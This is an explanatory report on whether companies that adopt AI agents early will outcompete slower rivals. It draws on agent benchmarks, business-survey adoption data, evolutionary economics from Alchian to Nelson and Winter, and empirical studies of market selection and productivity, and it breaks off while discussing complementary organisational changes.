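# Will companies that adopt AI agents early outcompete the rest? Market selection, reorganisation and the historical record

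## What is claimed about companies that adopt AI agents early?

Companies adopt new technology at very different speeds, and people who study business have long disagreed about what happens to the slow ones. AI agents have revived the disagreement. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself, rather than only answering questions. Some writers expect a process roughly like natural selection, in which companies that rebuild their work around agents grow and the rest shrink or close. Others expect the slow adopters to copy whatever works and catch up, so that few companies disappear because they adopted late.

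At a wholesaler that receives several hundred supplier invoices a week, a chatbot can explain to a clerk what a line on an invoice means. Without anyone typing instructions between steps, an agent can open the invoice when it arrives, find the matching order in the purchasing system, compare the quantities with the warehouse's delivery record, email the supplier about a missing pallet, and queue the payment for a manager to approve.

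### Adoption and reorganisation

Adoption means buying or using a technology, whether or not the work around it changes. The wholesaler has adopted agents once it starts using them, even if every invoice still needs three signatures and payments go out no sooner. Reorganisation means changing tasks, roles, workflows and management so that the company can use the technology well. The wholesaler might drop two of the signatures for small sums, move clerks from data entry to disputes, and ask suppliers to send invoices in a standard format.

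Economists drew this distinction well before AI, in work on general-purpose technologies: technologies, such as steam, electricity or computing, that most industries use, that keep improving and that prompt further inventions. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, take the main lesson of that work to be that adopting such a technology is no guarantee of using it effectively, since the gains depend on experiment, further investment and organisational change. They think generative AI fits the description, because OpenAI's business customers use it for writing, data analysis, legal work, finance and a good deal else. (OpenAI employed or paid all five researchers.)

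Productivity is output per unit of input. Labour productivity counts only workers as input, so the wholesaler's rises if four clerks handle the invoices that used to take six. Total factor productivity counts labour, capital and other measured inputs, so it includes the cost of the agents. A company that replaces a clerk with an equally expensive agent raises its labour productivity but not its total factor productivity.

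### What agents can do in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of task they can finish. Its staff estimate how long a skilled person needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and run the agents on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

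Twenty-seven hours, more than three working days, is the task length at which an agent fails half the time. A system that fails that often is too unreliable to pay invoices unattended. The rate at which horizons are growing is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

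Work inside companies is also messier than test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from their own internal use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Models are also weak at work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

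*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary commercial work. It uses 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers, such as product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

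In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had scored 15.8%, more than six times that, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In the same round of tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects from the index if they required talking to other people, physical work, or waiting to see whether the result succeeded, and such projects make up a large part of what companies do. Price is less of an obstacle than one might expect, since the Center for AI Safety capped spending for Fable 5 at $150 a project, below the median human fee. The cost of checking is harder to cut. An AI judge that the Center tried in place of people accepted 17.9% of one model's projects, while human evaluators had accepted 6.3%. A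 company that adopts agents therefore has to keep paying people who can tell good work from bad. The METR measure does not carry over to these projects, because agents did no worse on those that had taken people longer.

### The claim and its versions

The popular version of the claim is called "AI Darwinism". The business writer Brian Solis (2026), in *Something big is happening with AI*, describes it as "the survival-of-the-most-adaptive era of business", in which size and speed matter less than how fast a company learns and reinvents itself. Solis distinguishes adopting AI from adapting to it, and expects rewards only for adapting. On this account, the scarce resource is management with vision, fluency with AI and the willingness to rebuild a process from end to end. His evidence is limited, consisting mainly of OpenAI's finding that heavy users consume about seven times as much of ChatGPT's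 advanced reasoning as typical users do. That finding is about individual users and doesn't show whether any company has grown or closed as a result.

In *Agent Economy*, written for the venture capital firm Canaan, Sreekanti (2026) argues that when a company replaces a function with an agent, the jobs do not return when growth does. He says the company that moves in 2026 becomes "structurally, permanently cheaper", and its cost advantage grows every quarter until slower companies can no longer catch up. As precedent, he cites the S&P 500 index of large American companies, where only 53 of the 500 members from 1957 remain.

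That precedent is weaker evidence than he suggests. A company can leave the index without failing, because another company bought it or because newcomers outgrew it. The count also doesn't track which companies adopted which technology, or when. The word "permanently" is even harder to support. A laggard can buy the same agent next year, or probably a better one, so the claim needs a reason why buying later would not be enough. Sreekanti himself adds that companies that deploy agents faster than they can govern them will get into serious trouble, so adopting quickly also carries risk.

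Economists tend to leave out the biology and emphasize new companies. They argue that incumbents, the companies already in the market when the technology arrives, add AI to their existing jobs, approvals and software, while entrants, which start afterwards, design the company around it from the first day. Business then gradually moves from the old companies to the new. The economist Tyler Cowen has made a similar argument, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has extended the idea to firms staffed entirely by AI systems. There is some evidence that the new companies are built differently, though this doesn't show that they outcompete the old ones. Chatterji and colleagues cite work by Kim and Koning (2026), who found that "AI-native" startups are smaller and flatter, and have a higher share of engineers, than comparable firms.

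In Chatterji and colleagues' own data, American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, were larger and more valuable than those that did not, and spent more on research. A sample of public companies cannot contain young startups, so this result does not refute the economists' version. But many early adopters were strong incumbents before AI arrived, so if they go on to do well, AI may have had little to do with it.

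### Three propositions

All these versions run together three statements that can be true or false separately:

- Companies that adopt early do better than those that do not.
- Companies differ lastingly in their ability to reorganise.
- Markets move business toward the better companies.

Suppose two payroll bureaus in one town each serve 100 clients, charge each client $1,000 a month and spend $900 per client on the work. One bureau reorganises around AI agents, and its cost per client falls to $600. Its profit per client rises from $100 to $400, but it doesn't change its price. The clients see no difference in their payslips and dread changing provider in the middle of a tax year, so nobody moves. A year later the early adopter is more profitable than its rival, but each bureau still has 100 clients.

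The town has still gained. The average cost of serving a client has dropped from $900 to $750, entirely through within-company change, meaning improvement made by companies that stay in business. If the better bureau had cut its price and won half of its rival's clients, the average would have fallen further, to $675. The extra $75 would have come from reallocation, the movement of sales, workers and capital between companies, including through entry and exit. Market selection produces this movement as better-performing companies gain market share and worse ones lose it or close.

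If the slow bureau copies the fast one in the second year, both spend $600 per client, no client has moved, and the early lead is gone. The town saves more than in either of the other two cases, without any selection. The Darwinian story holds only if something stops the slow bureau from copying, even though anyone can buy the agent. Lasting differences in the ability to reorganise therefore matter a great deal to the argument, and a study showing that adopters earn more than non-adopters cannot settle it.

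### How many companies use AI

The main official measure of business AI use in the United States is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then asked about AI in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. Little or none of that jump was new adoption, because companies that used AI only for marketing, for example, now counted.

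The share on the wider question has since grown, from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to the Census series charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Businesses have also predicted their own behaviour fairly well. A Federal Reserve (2026) note reports that about 9% planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and roughly that share were using it by the end of June.

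Large companies are well ahead of smaller ones in adopting AI. The American figures below come from Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, which averages the six most recent surveys for each size of company. The British figures come from the Office for National Statistics' regular business survey, as reported in Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *More than Just Plug & Play*. The two surveys word their questions differently, so it is safer to compare how adoption rises with company size than to compare the adoption rates themselves.

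| Employees | US businesses using AI, to October 2026 (Willison) | UK businesses using AI, 2025 (Coyle and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 23.3% (1–4 employees), 21.1% (5–9) | 24.3% |
| 10–49 | 22.1% (10–19), 23.8% (20–49) | 27.2% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 35.6% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 38.2% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 44.4% |

AI use varies about as much by industry as by company size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI use in early May 2026 at 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail, compared with a national average of 19.8%. Later figures may be harder to compare because, since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly AI.

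All of these figures include firms that barely use AI. One use in two weeks is enough, and the Bureau's examples of AI long included voice recognition and machine learning, so a firm that transcribes its phone calls counts the same as the wholesaler whose agents run its invoices. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports Census data from the winter of 2025–26, in which 57% of the businesses using AI did so in three or fewer of the fifteen functions the Bureau asked about. In the same data, 18% of firms used AI, but the share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large employers are more likely to use it.

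Estimates of AI adoption vary widely with the question asked and the firms surveyed. Coyle and colleagues report that 8.6% of firms used AI in a British government survey for 2023, which counted only use "as part of processes or methods". Half the respondents said AI was not applicable to their business. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms were actively using AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Much of the gap between that and the Census figure probably comes from the mix of firms, because very small businesses dominate any simple count of American companies. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

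None of these surveys separates agents from the rest of AI. The closest to direct evidence is Chatterji and colleagues' records of ChatGPT Enterprise. The amount of text the product generated for its customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of that growth came from organisations that already had it. The package includes Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming, but as late as March 2026 ordinary chat still accounted for the overwhelming majority of these paying customers' use.

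## How would competition select among companies, and what would that predict?

The number of companies that use AI is not enough to predict what will happen to the others. Writers who expect the others to shrink borrow the idea of natural selection from biology. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others. If parents cannot pass on a useful trait, it is lost when they die.

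Companies have a rough counterpart for each requirement. They work in different ways, their ways of working tend to last from year to year, and the companies that work better may gain market share, which takes the place of offspring. Evolutionary economists call whatever lasts a "routine". Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, counts an organisation's skills, conventions, rules, procedures, strategies and technologies as routines. At the wholesaler with the supplier invoices, the rule that every invoice needs three signatures is a routine. New clerks learn it in their first week, and it will remain after the manager who introduced it has left, unless somebody abolishes it.

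### Survival without foresight

The modern argument starts with the economist Armen Alchian. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he objected to the textbook assumption that companies maximise profit. Under uncertainty, he argued, each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap, so the instruction to maximise profit is useless. He proposed asking instead which companies survive. A company survives by making some profit, and for that it only has to do better than its actual rivals, even if they all perform poorly.

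Alchian illustrated the idea with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the moving cars will be without knowing the drivers' reasons. Onlookers will call the lucky drivers wise. If the petrol stations move to another road, the moving cars will be found there instead, although no driver has changed course.

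The same reasoning led him to distrust interviews with managers. Suppose wages rise and every employer says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive and the industry's average labour per unit of capital falls anyway. Similarly, selection could strongly favour AI agents even if no manager in a survey reported changing anything because of them.

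Survival is also poor evidence of skill. Alchian took an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and about a dozen after a thousand years, if the players left the game to their heirs. So a century-old company may just have been lucky, and it is hard to tell without knowing how many companies started out with it. This is a reason to be careful with case studies of firms that adopted AI early and did well.

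Alchian did not think that companies behave at random, so he added two kinds of deliberate behaviour, imitation and trial and error. Companies copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common, and they sometimes hit on something new because they copy imperfectly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. He illustrated a weakness of trial and error with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. By always moving upward it can reach the top of its own rock, but it might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. Similarly, a company that adds agents to its existing jobs one at a time, and keeps each change that helps, might miss a better way of organising work that would make its results worse at first.

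Milton Friedman gave the argument its strongest form in a 1953 essay on method. He claimed that a company will prosper when its decisions match those of a well-informed profit-maximiser and lose resources when they do not, whether it decides by habit, chance or calculation. Economists could therefore treat surviving companies as if they maximised profit. Stephen Enke had made a similar argument in 1951, but only for the long run and only where firms actively compete. If Friedman was right and reorganising around AI agents is profitable, the companies that survive will be those that reorganised, whether or not their managers understood why it worked.

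### Winter's objections, routines and inertia

The economist Sidney Winter tried to model Friedman's claim in 1964 and found that it held only under strict conditions. Tokumaru reviews the objections Winter raised in that work and in a later paper.

- A market rewards what a company does, and different rules can lead to the same action. At the going price, a company that maximises profit and one that follows a crude rule of thumb may both produce the right amount and break even, so both survive. They will part ways only if conditions change, and the new conditions would have to last long enough to drive the weaker one out.
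- Selection takes time, so companies must behave consistently for long enough to be sorted. If a company's conduct this year had no causal link to its conduct last year, there would be nothing to select.
- Badly run companies can dominate an industry if enough of them keep entering it.
- Growth changes the environment. When the successful companies expand, they push up the prices of what they buy, and they may not be the most profitable ones at the new prices.

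The last objection could apply directly to AI. If companies built around agents grow quickly, they will compete for the same computing power and the same few engineers, and part of their cost advantage may go to the suppliers.

Later work raised further doubts about whether profit predicts survival. In a 1986 simulation by Ulrich Witt, which Tokumaru describes, profit-maximising firms earned the most but survived less well than firms that followed adaptive rules, mainly because they kept no spare capacity for unexpected changes in demand. Winter also pointed out that markets select among whole companies, so a brilliant solution in one department can offset blunders in others, and imitators may copy both. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, went further and questioned what it means to call a company a maximiser.

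Winter's requirement that behaviour persist became the foundation of *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, which he published with Richard Nelson in 1982. The book compares routines to genes and distinguishes three kinds. Some run daily operations with the equipment a company already has, like the wholesaler's signature rule. Some govern investment, like its annual software budget. Some change the other routines, like the way it handles a proposal to drop the signature rule. This third kind gives a more exact meaning to a lasting difference in the ability to reorganise, because two companies can own the same agents and run the same daily routines but differ in how they change them. *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics*, a later survey (Nelson and Winter, 2002), still describes skills and routines as shaped by learning and selection.

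Friedman's shortcut of treating companies "as if" they maximised profits is also less useful for predicting the effects of AI, because AI changes the conditions companies face. *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change* (Nelson, 1995) reports that most evolutionary economists think knowing that companies behave this way is only a start on predicting what they will do when conditions change. Many also think the outcome depends on the order of events, so the same technology could leave different companies ahead if events happened in a different order.

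The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that inertia in organisations is a product of selection. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. To do that, an organisation has to reproduce its structure almost exactly from day to day, which makes the structure hard to change. Hannan and Freeman thought that changing an organisation's core (its mission, lines of authority, main technology or marketing strategy) temporarily raises its risk of failure, even when the change would eventually benefit it. Populations of organisations would then change mostly as new organisations replace old ones. On this account, the habits that have let a payroll bureau survive by paying people correctly every month for decades also make it slow to reorganise around AI agents.

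### Do companies choose?

In 1952, Edith Penrose published the best-known attack on comparing competition among companies to biological selection. She objected that companies have no genes and that people run them deliberately. Levallois explains in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* that she accepted analogies as illustrations but thought Alchian's was meant as an explanation, which would require the two processes to be alike in the relevant way. She thought they differed in the most important respect, because an entrepreneur's conscious search for profit is a main cause of what happens to a firm, and the analogy leaves this out.

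Tokumaru describes two further objections, both from Penrose. She argued that without motives companies would not compete, so competition could not eliminate any of them. She also argued that companies respond to uncertainty by changing their surroundings, so to predict the survivors an economist would have to foresee every reaction to every reaction, which nobody can do.

Penrose also worried that describing the growth of firms as a law of nature surrounds it with an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability" and draws attention away from ethics and public policy. In a footnote she quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest". Her worry applies fairly well to "AI Darwinism", a phrase that can make a decision to cut staff sound inevitable. Levallois adds that Penrose softened later in life and praised the evolutionary economics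 of Nelson, Winter and Hodgson.

According to *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing* (Garcia Gojon, 2023), Alchian replied in 1953 that the theory stands without the biological analogy, and that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them. A manager may know that low costs are necessary and still fail to achieve them. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), also by Levallois, supports the first point by tracing the logic of Alchian's argument to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts the behaviour of a gas without following each molecule. Alchian had noted the resemblance himself in a footnote.

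I̶n̶

Both were partly right.

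## How strongly do real markets favour the more productive company?

Productivity varies widely among companies in the same industry, which would not happen if markets quickly closed the least productive ones. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reviews research on individual factories and firms. Within narrow American manufacturing industries, such as saw blades, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th, from the same measured labour, machinery and materials. In China and India the ratio is above five to one.

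Some of this gap comes from what the statistics leave out. For instance, a plant may look efficient because its workers are unusually skilled. But Syverson notes that the differences are so large that the choice of method rarely changes the results.

The gaps also last, with a plant keeping on average 60% to 80% of its lead or deficit from one year to the next. If that rate held, between 8% and 33% of a lead would remain after five years. An unproductive plant can therefore stay unproductive for a long time. But some versions of the AI argument require an ordinary lead to be permanent, and these figures don't suggest that it is.

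Wide productivity gaps can persist even when market selection works, as they do in a simple model set out by Syverson. A new company pays to enter an industry and only then learns how productive it is. It closes if it cannot cover its fixed costs, so no company below a certain productivity cut-off stays in business. Above the cut-off, the better companies are larger, but none takes the whole market, because a company that keeps expanding faces rising costs or has to lower its price to find more customers. The strength of selection then depends on how high the cut-off is and how much more the better companies sell. A cut-off is lenient if it allows plants that need nearly twice the leaders' inputs to survive.

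### Survival, profit and growth

More productive companies are more likely to survive, and Syverson reports this pattern in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have studied. But companies survive by making money, which is slightly different from being efficient. Most studies measure output by revenue, which reflects both efficiency and price.

Suppose one payroll bureau handles 25 clients per employee and charges each $800 a month, while another handles 20 and charges $1,000. Both take in $20,000 per employee, so they look equally productive, although the first does 25% more work per person. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), avoided this problem by studying industries with separate records of each producer's prices and quantities. Physically efficient plants tended to charge less, which lowered their revenue.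 As a result, earlier studies had understated how much both efficiency and strong demand help a plant survive. Demand mattered a great deal even where producers made nearly identical goods, so an inefficient company with loyal customers can outlast a more efficient one that lacks them.

For markets to select the better companies, those companies have to grow as well as survive. In *Corporate performances and market selection*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues compared value added per worker with profit margins and sales growth at manufacturers with at least 20 employees, in France from 1989 to 2004 and in Italy from 1991 to 2004. Efficient firms earned persistently higher margins, but the link from either efficiency or profit to growth was much weaker, if it existed at all. Relative productivity accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the variation in growth rates. This matches the payroll town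 at the start of the report, where the better bureau makes more money but has the same 100 clients.

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) repeated the exercise on 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly for 2000 to 2007. It also counted each firm's average productivity over the whole period, which the earlier study had left out, and the share rose.

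| Country | Share of variation in sales growth that productivity accounts for (median industry) | Share of industry productivity growth from workers shifting between existing firms (median industry) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 19% | 10% |
| Germany | 18% | −1% |
| Britain | 14% | 6% |
| United States | 15% | 9% |

Nearly all the rest of the productivity growth came from improvements within firms. The negative German figure means that, in the median industry, workers moved slightly toward less productive firms. Market selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States, which have more lightly regulated markets, than in France and Germany. Its effect within the same industry also varied by country. In textiles, shifts between firms supplied 57% of productivity growth in France but reduced it in the other three countries.

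A firm's sales growth depended far more on recent changes in its productivity than on how productive it already was. In the typical industry, a firm that raised its output per worker by 10% sold about 2% more that year. The previous year's productivity had an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction, so a firm that only kept its lead grew no faster than other firms. If the same relationship held for AI, a company that used agents to raise output per worker by 50% would get a one-time sales gain of roughly 8%. That is a long extrapolation from ordinary years to an unusual event, but the result is very far from an advantage that compounds every quarter.

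Dosi and colleagues think their method probably overstates the link between productivity and growth, because things they could not measure, such as research spending, tend to raise both. The results may also understate selection in other ways. The researchers could not tell a firm that closed from one whose records were missing, so the figures describe selection only among firms that stay open. The American firms in the sample were also all listed on the stock exchange, and the study found stronger selection among small and medium-sized firms than among large ones.

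One would expect markets to select most harshly among new companies. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) found that productivity helped young American firms survive, while relative profitability had no significant effect. Even so, these differences explained only a modest part of which firms closed. Market selection through growth was stronger in services, in low-tech industries and in industries that a few large firms did not dominate.

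### Companies respond less than they did

The link between productivity and growth also seems to have weakened. Jobs in the United States now move between businesses less than they used to. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, asked whether this is because the fortunes of businesses differ less than before or because businesses react less to a given difference. They found that differences in productivity had grown, while hiring and firing had become less sensitive to them.

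An earlier version of the study, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), combines about two million yearly observations of factories from 1981 to 2010 with data on output per worker for firms across the private economy from the late 1990s onward. After 2000, young high-tech manufacturers responded to productivity only about half as strongly as at the 1990s peak, and young high-tech firms in the whole economy about two thirds as strongly. In the paper's simulation, the weaker response reduced productivity growth in high-tech manufacturing by as much as two percentage points a year by 2010. The 2020 article is more cautious and describes the evidence of a drag on productivity as suggestive.

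Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raised the fair objection that only the later period contains the recession of 2008 and 2009. The factory data stop in 2010, so they contain hardly any normal years after the crash.

Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues (2025), in *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe*, found a similar decline in comparable data they collected from 19 countries. The rate at which jobs move between existing firms had fallen by 21% on average, and sales moved less too. As in America, firms in many of these countries had become less responsive to productivity, but in Europe productivity changes had also become more alike from firm to firm.

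Economists usually blame a weaker response on the cost of hiring and firing. Biondi and colleagues found this an unlikely cause in detailed German manufacturing data. When German firms became more productive, they increasingly widened the margin between price and cost and moved to methods that need less labour. Both responses could matter for AI agents. A company that keeps its price the same and takes the savings as profit wins no customers from its rivals. A company that replaces staff with agents might gain customers while its workforce shrinks, so a study that tracks only jobs would count it as a loser.

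### What sets the strength

Markets favour productive companies more strongly when customers can switch easily, as ready-mixed concrete shows. Concrete varies little between plants but is expensive to transport, so builders can choose only among nearby plants. Where there are many, a badly run plant cannot charge enough to cover its costs, because its customers will buy from another. Syverson compared American areas with more and less construction. In the areas with denser construction, the least productive plants were more productive than their counterparts elsewhere, average productivity was higher and the spread was narrower. Good concrete plants are unlikely to have caused the extra construction, because concrete is a small part of the cost of a building. Customers can also be tied to a supplier by the trouble of switching, as when a payroll client dreads changing provider in the middle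 of a tax year.

Large market shares seem to have a similar effect. Llavador Peralt (2025), in *The Granular Drag on Growth*, argues that when a few firms make most of an industry's sales, sales have less room to move between firms, which lowers expected productivity growth. The paper finds support for this in Swedish company data.

Weak competition also gives companies less reason to improve. Syverson describes a model by Holmes, Levine and Schmitz in which a new method disrupts production while the company retrains people and adjusts equipment. A company with high margins loses more profit on each sale it misses during the disruption, so it has more reason to delay the change.

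Iron ore mining in Minnesota is a good example of competition raising productivity without much selection. High transport costs protected the mines for decades, until Brazilian ore began to reach the Great Lakes at a similar price in about 1980. The mines had strict rules about which worker could do which task. They then negotiated looser rules and cut overhead staff. Output per worker-hour, which had been about two tons for decades, reached four by 1985. Almost all of the gain came from existing mines improving. The industry's recovery within five years is a counterexample to Sreekanti's claim, in his essay on the agent economy, that "Darwin doesn't do turnarounds".

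Regulation can remove the competitive pressure on companies to be productive. The US Sugar Act of 1934 paid farmers for the sugar contained in their beets, restricted imports and limited competition among refiners. Farmers grew the largest beets they could, although larger beets yield less sugar per ton, and refiners had little reason to extract more. The yield of refined sugar from a ton of beets had risen from 215 pounds in 1900 to 310 pounds when the act passed, but it fell to 240 pounds by the act's repeal in 1974. It then began to rise, but in 2004 it was still below the 1934 level.

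Ownership also matters, but its effects vary. When American states reformed their electricity markets in the 1990s, investor-owned power plants improved most and municipal plants least. Privatisation raised factories' productivity by more than 15% on average in Romania but lowered it slightly in Russia. Patient owners, such as families, can keep a weak company open for longer than outside investors would. But in a survey of more than 700 medium-sized firms that Syverson reviews, family ownership by itself was associated with better management, and the badly managed firms were those where the founder's eldest son had inherited the top job.

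### Cowen's slow sectors

In *AI's Effect on the US Economy Will Be Wildly Uneven*, an October 2024 column in Advisor Perspectives, Tyler Cowen bases a forecast about AI on how easily organisations in different sectors go out of business. A programming firm has no guaranteed customers, and if it fails to deliver, a competitor will. A large state university that teaches badly may lose some students, but it will probably still exist in a few decades. A charity that does poor work can go on receiving bequests from donors who died before they found out. Cowen concludes that sectors with easy entry and exit will face heavy pressure to adopt AI, and that much of government, education, health care and the non-profit world will not.

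By May 2026, Cowen estimated that 40% to 50% of the American economy will be "very slow to adjust" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). He therefore expects AI to raise annual growth from 2% to 2.5%, not to the 20% or 40% that some people in Silicon Valley predict.

The estimate of 40% to 50% is a rough judgement from a conference talk. The distinction behind it is sound, and the power plants and sugar refiners both fit it. However, slow sectors alone don't explain Cowen's growth forecast. Suppose 45% of the economy gains nothing from AI. The other 55% would have to grow only about 0.9 points faster for the whole economy to grow half a point faster. So Cowen is also predicting a fairly modest effect in the sectors that are supposed to change quickly. If those sectors grew 20 points faster, the whole economy would initially grow about 11 points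 faster, even if the slow sectors gained nothing.

The rest of the gap has to come from Cowen's other arguments in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). Sectors that improve slowly tend to take up a growing share of the economy, so the slow half gets larger as the fast half gets more efficient. Faster sectors also run into bottlenecks. For example, if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the regulator's approvals would still limit how many reached patients. And where people and AI work together, the weakest member may set the pace, and that will increasingly be the human. Cowen describes the extra half point as "very much a guess".

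Even if all of that is true, the risk of closure may not be what makes companies adopt AI. Shops open and close often, yet American retailers use AI less than the average business, according to the Census Bureau. The information sector, where use is about twice the average, fits Cowen's prediction much better. The kind of work a sector does could explain both cases at least as well as its rate of closure.

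Laggards in fast sectors such as software and consulting could also survive longer than Cowen expects, if competition works there as it does in manufacturing. Manufacturers in four rich countries face plenty of competition, yet in the typical industry productivity explains less than a fifth of the differences in their growth. The 2024 column predicted that programming consultancies that did not keep pace would be gone "in a year or two". That forecast is hard to check because the column gives no way of identifying those firms.

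### The 53 companies left from 1957

As a precedent for the selection he predicts, Sreekanti says that only 53 of the companies in the S&P 500 in 1957 are still in it, but he gives no source. If the figure is correct, an average of about 3.2% of the remaining members left each year over those 69 years. At that rate, a member has roughly a 72% chance of still being there after ten years. Even if every departure had been a failure, this would be much slower than the selection he predicts for companies that delay adopting agents by a few quarters.

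Many of the companies that left the index may not have failed. The index has about 500 places, so a newcomer normally gets in only when another company drops out, even if every company is doing well. A member that grew by 2% a year from 1957, while the total value of companies in the market grew by 7% a year, would now be nearly four times its original size. It would almost certainly have lost its place, despite being profitable throughout. A company also leaves when its owners take it private, though its business may be unchanged.

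Mergers are harder to classify. When two members merge, one name disappears from the list, but the factories, staff and customers may carry on under the other name. Some mergers are a form of market selection, because they move assets to people who use them better. Maksimovic and Phillips, whose research Syverson reviews, found that American factories became more productive on average after one company sold them to another, and that the sellers tended to sell their weaker lines of business. But Schoar found that when conglomerates bought their way into new industries, the plants they acquired improved while the ones they already owned got worse, apparently because managers shifted their attention to the new purchases.

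## Why can some companies reorganise work around AI agents when others cannot?

Markets have been slow to move business toward better companies, so a company that falls behind would normally have years to copy its rivals. Most explanations of why some companies still fail to copy them start with how the steps of a company's work depend on one another.

### One claim, before and after

Suppose a customer of a small home insurer reports that her washing machine has flooded the kitchen. A call-centre clerk writes down what happened, and a second clerk checks whether her policy covers the damage. A claims handler asks her for photos and a repair quote, and later works out what the insurer owes. A supervisor approves the payment and the accounts team sends it. These six steps take 75 minutes of work, but she waits twelve days because her file spends most of that time in somebody's queue.

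The insurer could start by giving everyone an agent. The agents would write up the clerk's notes and draft the handler's emails, which might cut the work to 50 minutes. The customer would still wait almost twelve days, because her file would pass through the same queues.

The insurer would reorganise by letting one agent follow the claim from beginning to end. During the first conversation, the agent checks the policy and asks for the photos and the quote. It then compares the quote with usual repair prices. If the claim is under $1,000 and nothing looks odd, the agent pays it the same day. Otherwise, a handler gets the complete file and can decide at once. Staff also re-examine one in ten of the claims the agent paid.

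If 70 of every 100 claims are simple, and handlers spend 40 minutes on each of the other 30 claims and 20 minutes re-examining each of seven simple ones, the 100 claims take 1,340 minutes of work. They used to take 7,500. The insurer saves about 103 hours, worth roughly $3,080 at $30 an hour. But six extra wrong payments of $500 would use up nearly all of that, so the new arrangement saves money only if the agent is reliable and the checks are good.

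Little of this reorganisation involves software. Somebody has to let the agent spend money, decide who is responsible for its mistakes, take approvals away from the supervisor and find other work for the clerks. Several departments have to agree, and the insurer could end up worse off if it made only some of the changes.

### Why one change at a time can fail

Two changes are complementary when each is worth more if the company also makes the other. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, used this idea to explain why factories were replacing mass production with a package of changes: flexible equipment, a wider range of products, higher quality, faster response to customers and new forms of organisation.

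The insurer's yearly profit, in thousands of dollars, might look like this:

| | Old organisation | New organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Old tools** | 100 | 90 |
| **AI agents** | 95 | 130 |

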